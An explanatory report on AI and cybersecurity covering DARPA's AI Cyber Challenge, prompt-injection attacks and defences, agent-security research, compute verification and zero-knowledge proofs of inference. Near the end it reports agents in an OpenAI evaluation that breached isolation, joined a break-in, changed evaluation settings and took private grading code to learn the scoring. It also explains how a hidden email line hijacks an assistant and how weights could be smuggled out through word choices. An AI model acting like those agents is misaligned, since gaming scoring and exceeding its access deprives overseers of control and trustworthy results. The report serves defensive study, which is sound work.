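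DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in real open-source software, rather than flags as XBOW had done. Each team built a system that had to find and fix flaws without human help. The field narrowed from 42 teams to seven finalists, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. Andrew Carney's keynote was scheduled for the day before DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON, so he probably could not reveal the result.

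In the final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code. They scored points for patching flaws quickly and judging bug reports correctly, with higher scores for accurate submissions. The table uses the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so early press reports give lower percentages.

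| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

Because DARPA knew where the planted flaws were, it could count the ones that every team missed, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The finalists also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs. As CyberScoop reported, no team patched any of the six unplanted flaws in C, an older language that much basic software still depends on.

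DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is generous because a "task" was any single success, such as proving that a flaw existed or patching it, according to the results slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Seven teams worked on the same software, so many of these successes were duplicates. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, which is still cheap for security work.

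Only $82,000 of the money went to language models, and most of the rest paid for ordinary computing. This fits Carney's conclusion that AI is most valuable when combined with older techniques.

Team Atlanta, a group from Samsung and three universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reported that its system was more than 90% accurate and had written the longest patch of the contest, at over 300 lines. Four of the seven teams released their systems as open source that day, and DARPA offered teams another $1.4 million for using the technology in critical infrastructure.

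### Proving that software is correct

Jason Gross of Theorem Labs had a session called "Massively Accelerating Software Verification". Formal verification can prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, whereas a patch removes one flaw. A programmer states exactly what the program must do or never do, then writes a mathematical proof that it complies. A separate program, called a proof checker, checks every step of the proof.

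A proof can cover every input, even when there are too many to test. A function that compares two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, a number with 39 digits. But proofs are laborious, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI suits this work because nobody has to trust the model, just as nobody has to trust a hacking agent that must produce a flag. The proof checker will reject a bad proof however convincing it looks, so the model can fail many times without doing much harm.

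How much a proof guarantees depends on the statement it proves. The seL4 proof showed that the code meets its full specification. A narrower proof might show only that no input up to a set size can crash a program with a memory error. That would rule out a common and dangerous kind of flaw, but it would not cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw, such as one that gives a stranger access to someone's account.

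### Whether attack or defence has gained more

Yaron Singer of Cisco planned to argue for open innovation in AI for cybersecurity. A common argument for openness is that most defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, cannot build AI security tools themselves. DARPA's release of the finalists' systems follows the same logic, though attackers can download them too.

Anthropic took the opposite approach in April 2026, keeping Mythos Preview off general release and using it to look for flaws in critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. RAND found that public models can also carry out complex attacks for people with little knowledge of hacking, so restricting one model protects defenders only in part.

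Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone then fixes them, and XBOW's backlog in 2025 was an early sign that fixing could be a problem. Forescout, a security company, has since concluded that deciding which flaws matter and patching them is now harder than finding them. It noted that HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, had paused bug bounties, saying that AI-assisted research was finding more flaws, and faster.

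On this evidence, AI has so far helped attackers more than defenders. In two years, models went from barely managing beginner's tasks to taking over a simulated company network. An attacker can use such an ability immediately, at least against a weakly defended target. A defender with a newly found flaw needs a patch that breaks nothing else, a maintainer who will accept it and users who will install it. AI has made patches faster to write, with DARPA's finalists taking 45 minutes on average, but has done much less to get them accepted and installed.

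AI is also weaker at some other defensive work. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) tested models on threat hunting, the search for signs that someone has already broken in. In April 2026 no model passed, and the best one met the required standard on only 5 of 13 types of attacker behaviour.

Defenders do have advantages that take longer to show. Developers can give an agent their full source code, and XBOW's agents found more flaws when they had it. One good patch protects everyone who installs it, and a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks. Patching in C also seems to have improved since DARPA's final. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, described a 2026 service that sends open-source projects AI-written patches for memory flaws in C and C++. Engineers still review every patch before it goes out, which limits how fast the service can work.

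## Securing AI agents and verifying what AI computers run

Security teams that use AI agents also take on a new weakness. A language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text in that material to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain a line in white letters on a white background telling the assistant to forward the user's bank statement to a stranger. The user cannot see the line, but the assistant reads it and may obey.

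### Partial defences or safer designs

According to the AI Security Forum's abstract, Joshua Saxe planned to argue in his keynote that no universal, risk-free fix for such attacks exists, and that this is normal in security. The industry spent years looking for universal answers to malware and ransomware. In his view, a changing mix of partial measures lowered the risk to an acceptable level instead, and the same would happen with agent security.

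Saxe had helped to build one such measure, LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source filters that Meta runs around its own agents (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). PromptGuard 2 scans text for attempts to override a model's instructions. AlignmentCheck, which was still experimental, checks an agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent has stopped pursuing the user's goal. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code the agent writes. Saxe and his co-authors called the system a final layer of defence, meant to catch what other measures miss.

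*Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Meta's results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, 17.6% of attacks succeeded without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases.

A tenfold cut is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 17.6%, ten emails give an attacker an 86% chance. At 1.7%, a hundred emails give an 82% chance, and sending them costs almost nothing. But a security team can notice dozens of blocked attempts, which is how partial measures are supposed to help each other.

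The test may also overstate how well the defence works. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reported that two simple filters achieved zero or the lowest attack success on AgentDojo and three similar tests, but it found bugs, flawed scoring and weak attacks in such tests.

Other researchers would rather design systems so that injected text cannot trigger a harmful action. Web developers faced a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms. The lasting fix was to send the command and the user's text to the database separately. An agent could similarly use two models, one that receives only the user's request and decides which tools to use, and another that reads the emails but has no tools. The hidden line could still spoil the summary but could not make the agent send the bank statement.

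Nichols, Nevo and Greaves recommend this kind of separation in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) but class it as an open problem. It is hard because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in an inbox, a stranger's text has to influence where the money goes. The design can still limit the damage, for example by allowing payments only to known suppliers and up to a fixed sum. Safe design therefore looks most promising for narrow jobs. Saxe's argument is more convincing for general assistants and "AI colleagues", which were his main concern.

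His comparison with malware is less complete. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, also treats access control, monitoring and secure inputs as old concerns, but adds that agents bring new ones. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of an agent that exceeds its intended role because small errors add up over many steps, with no attacker involved.

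### A research agenda for agents

Nicole Nichols, Sella Nevo and Mark Greaves were to discuss their report at the forum, seven weeks after it came out. The report contains nearly 40 proposals in three areas. It grew out of a workshop that Palo Alto Networks, RAND and Schmidt Sciences held for researchers from companies and universities, and attendees of the Paris forum gave early feedback on it.

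To protect agents from outsiders, Nichols and colleagues propose a parts list for each agent, so that its owner can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. They also propose a way for agents to prove their identity to each other. Finally, they suggest disposable agents, each copied from a checked template for a single job. This avoids having to prove that an agent is trustworthy again after an attack, which nobody yet knows how to do.

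Another area is protecting users from their own agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare health insurance policies. An agent that collects only arguments for a particular insurer has betrayed the user, even if the user would have chosen that insurer anyway, whereas one that overlooks an important fact has just done the job badly. Restricting the agent's permissions cannot prevent this betrayal, because the agent needs access to do the job.

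Users could instead check what the agent did, but a complete log may be too long to read and an AI-written summary may be wrong. Nichols and colleagues want research on reliable summaries and logs that the agent cannot alter. They also propose that agents write code for their actions and that a separate program check the code before running it.

The last area is protecting everyone else from malicious agents. Proposals include decoy systems that attract them, shared reports of attacks, and methods for spotting agents that secretly cooperate. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to build a detector for malicious agents when few exist yet.

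The workshop participants repeatedly asked for a standard, realistic test environment, and UK AISI's simulated networks now meet part of that need. The report does not rank its proposals, so it is a better guide for funders than for a company with a limited budget. The proposals range from tamper-proof logs, which need only known techniques, to proving that an agent cannot deceive its user, which would take major advances. In *Securing AI Agents*, written for her employer, Palo Alto Networks, Nichols said the report offers no "silver bullets", a view fairly close to Saxe's.

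Camille Stewart Gloster's fireside chat was about threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how, and why. She planned to discuss how defenders should do this when the system keeps changing. Nichols and colleagues list several assumptions that agents undermine, and a threat model needs revising if it assumes, for example, that a person approves every critical decision or that trusted and untrusted systems are clearly separated.

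Buck Shlegeris's two sessions were about AI agents as insider threats. A large example came a year later, in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which METR investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

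OpenAI also reported that five agents had run commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. It called the break-in a "warning shot". The agents' apparent motive came from the evaluation, not from text planted by an outsider, so defending only against prompt injection would probably not have helped.

### Checking another party's computers

Mauricio Baker's workshop covered two uses for a trustworthy record of what computers ran, focusing on the open problems in software and machine learning. A company needs such a record to catch agents misusing its computers, and a government that has agreed with a rival to limit AI needs one for computers it does not own.

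It drew on a paper from the previous month, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Prover, which runs the computers, and a Verifier, which checks them. The Prover has to show what it did without handing over its model weights, data or code. One option is a small, sealed computer cluster that both sides guard. The Verifier supplies the machines so that it can trust the tests, while the Prover controls what information leaves the cluster. A whole model can go in, but only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

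The Prover first declares its large clusters and what it used them for. The Verifier then has to answer four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared clusters also do undeclared work?
- Does the Prover have hidden clusters?

Someone who wants to cheat will target the weakest check. If three checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time, but the search for hidden clusters would succeed only 30% of the time, they can use a hidden cluster and face about a 30% risk of being caught.

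The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work that does not match the chips' signed records | Hackers may defeat the features, and the Verifier may not trust the manufacturer |
| Devices that sample data passing between chips | False descriptions of work, and large undeclared jobs | The devices need development and could hide spying tools |
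| Power meters and other sensors, with partial re-running of the work | Unexplained power use, and results that do not reproduce | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of any violation | People may lie successfully |
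| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden clusters | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The Verifier can check a training run without re-running all of it. If the Prover faked 5% of the segments and the Verifier re-runs 60 chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one fake is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%, however long the run was. But a Prover may be able to forge segments that reproduce correctly even though it never did the training. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

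They consider only the three layers based on people close to ready. Whistleblower programmes, for example, need no new technology. Without much more research and testing, a determined state could probably get around the other three layers. Some chips already have relevant security features, which UK AISI has used in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

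A government that needed an agreement soon would therefore have to rely on the layers whose success rate is hardest to estimate. It would also check only activity on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for months, so a thief running one stolen model on a few machines could easily escape notice.

Nora Ammann's workshop was about building checks into the hardware. She planned to argue that hardware-enabled verification, if it also protected privacy, could avoid the trade-off many people see between wide access to AI and tight restrictions on it. Wide access makes misuse more likely, while tight restrictions can slow innovation and concentrate power. A supplier could then sell chips to a customer it did not fully trust, and the customer could show that it was following the rules without revealing its data. Small groups were to work on parts of such a system, including sensors, tamper-resistant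 cases and secure ways to update the devices.

Some proposed hardware would also enforce rules by preventing forbidden work from running. Whoever controls it might be able to shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. This would reduce the risk of abuse but also make it easier for one party to block a justified shutdown.

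### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Yogev Bar-On's talk was about zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He planned to argue that AI is well suited to them and that they could help prevent the theft and sabotage of model weights. Bar-On had co-founded Attestable that year to develop the idea. The company has since raised $20 million, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*.

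A developer could use such a proof to show that a particular model produced a particular output:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. It cannot later substitute other weights without the fingerprint failing to match.
2. It converts the model's arithmetic to whole numbers with fixed rounding rules. Ordinary AI calculations can vary slightly from run to run, and the proof needs exactly one correct result.
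3. It runs the model on the user's prompt, records the intermediate values and commits to those too.
4. Software expresses each step of the calculation as equations that the recorded values must satisfy.
5. Random numbers that the developer cannot choose combine the equations into a much smaller set of checks. If any equation is false, the checks will almost certainly fail.
6. The developer masks its answers to the checks with more random numbers, so that they reveal nothing about the weights.
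7. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the output. It never needs the weights.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, shows why random checks are efficient. Suppose a developer says that multiplying the matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. A checker can pick a random vector *r* and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. If each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns, this test takes 75 million multiplications, whereas recomputing *AB* the standard way takes 125 billion. If *C* is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a prime near two billion, the test misses the error at most about once in two billion tries.

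### What proofs cost

Checking a proof can take little computing, but producing one takes far more than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper's method prepares its proof in milliseconds by checking only selected paths through the network, but it reveals the weights on those paths.

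Two systems from November 2026 are much faster than zkLLM. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, handles about 111 tokens per second on one chip for a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only 16 billion parameters per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a 70- to 95-fold overhead.

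Few providers would pay that much to prove every reply. They could commit to all their replies and prove a random 1% of them, but even this would add roughly 40 to 95% to their computing costs. That might be worthwhile for military or medical customers, but hardly for everyday requests such as recipes.

Sable covers every token of a reply, including random choices between possible words, but is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs and recommends the current version for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but does not check random word choices or detect when a reply has been cut short.

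Converting a model to whole numbers also changes it a little. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, so the practical loss may be small.

Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token check. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens.

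### What a proof cannot show

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the most direct use, which is letting a customer detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the replies. The proof does not show that the model is safe or that its answer is true. If someone tampered with the weights before the developer published the fingerprint, the altered model would pass every check.

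A proof alone also does not stop an intruder from stealing the weights, since copying them does not affect any reply. Proofs could help if a checkpoint at the edge of the network let out only replies with valid proofs, which would make it harder to disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. But FlashProve does not check the random choice of words, so an intruder could hide data in it unless something else checks it. The checkpoint would also have to cover every way data could leave the building.

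For Baker's problem, a proof of inference can show only whether declared work happened as described. A developer could attach a valid proof to every public reply while training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre.
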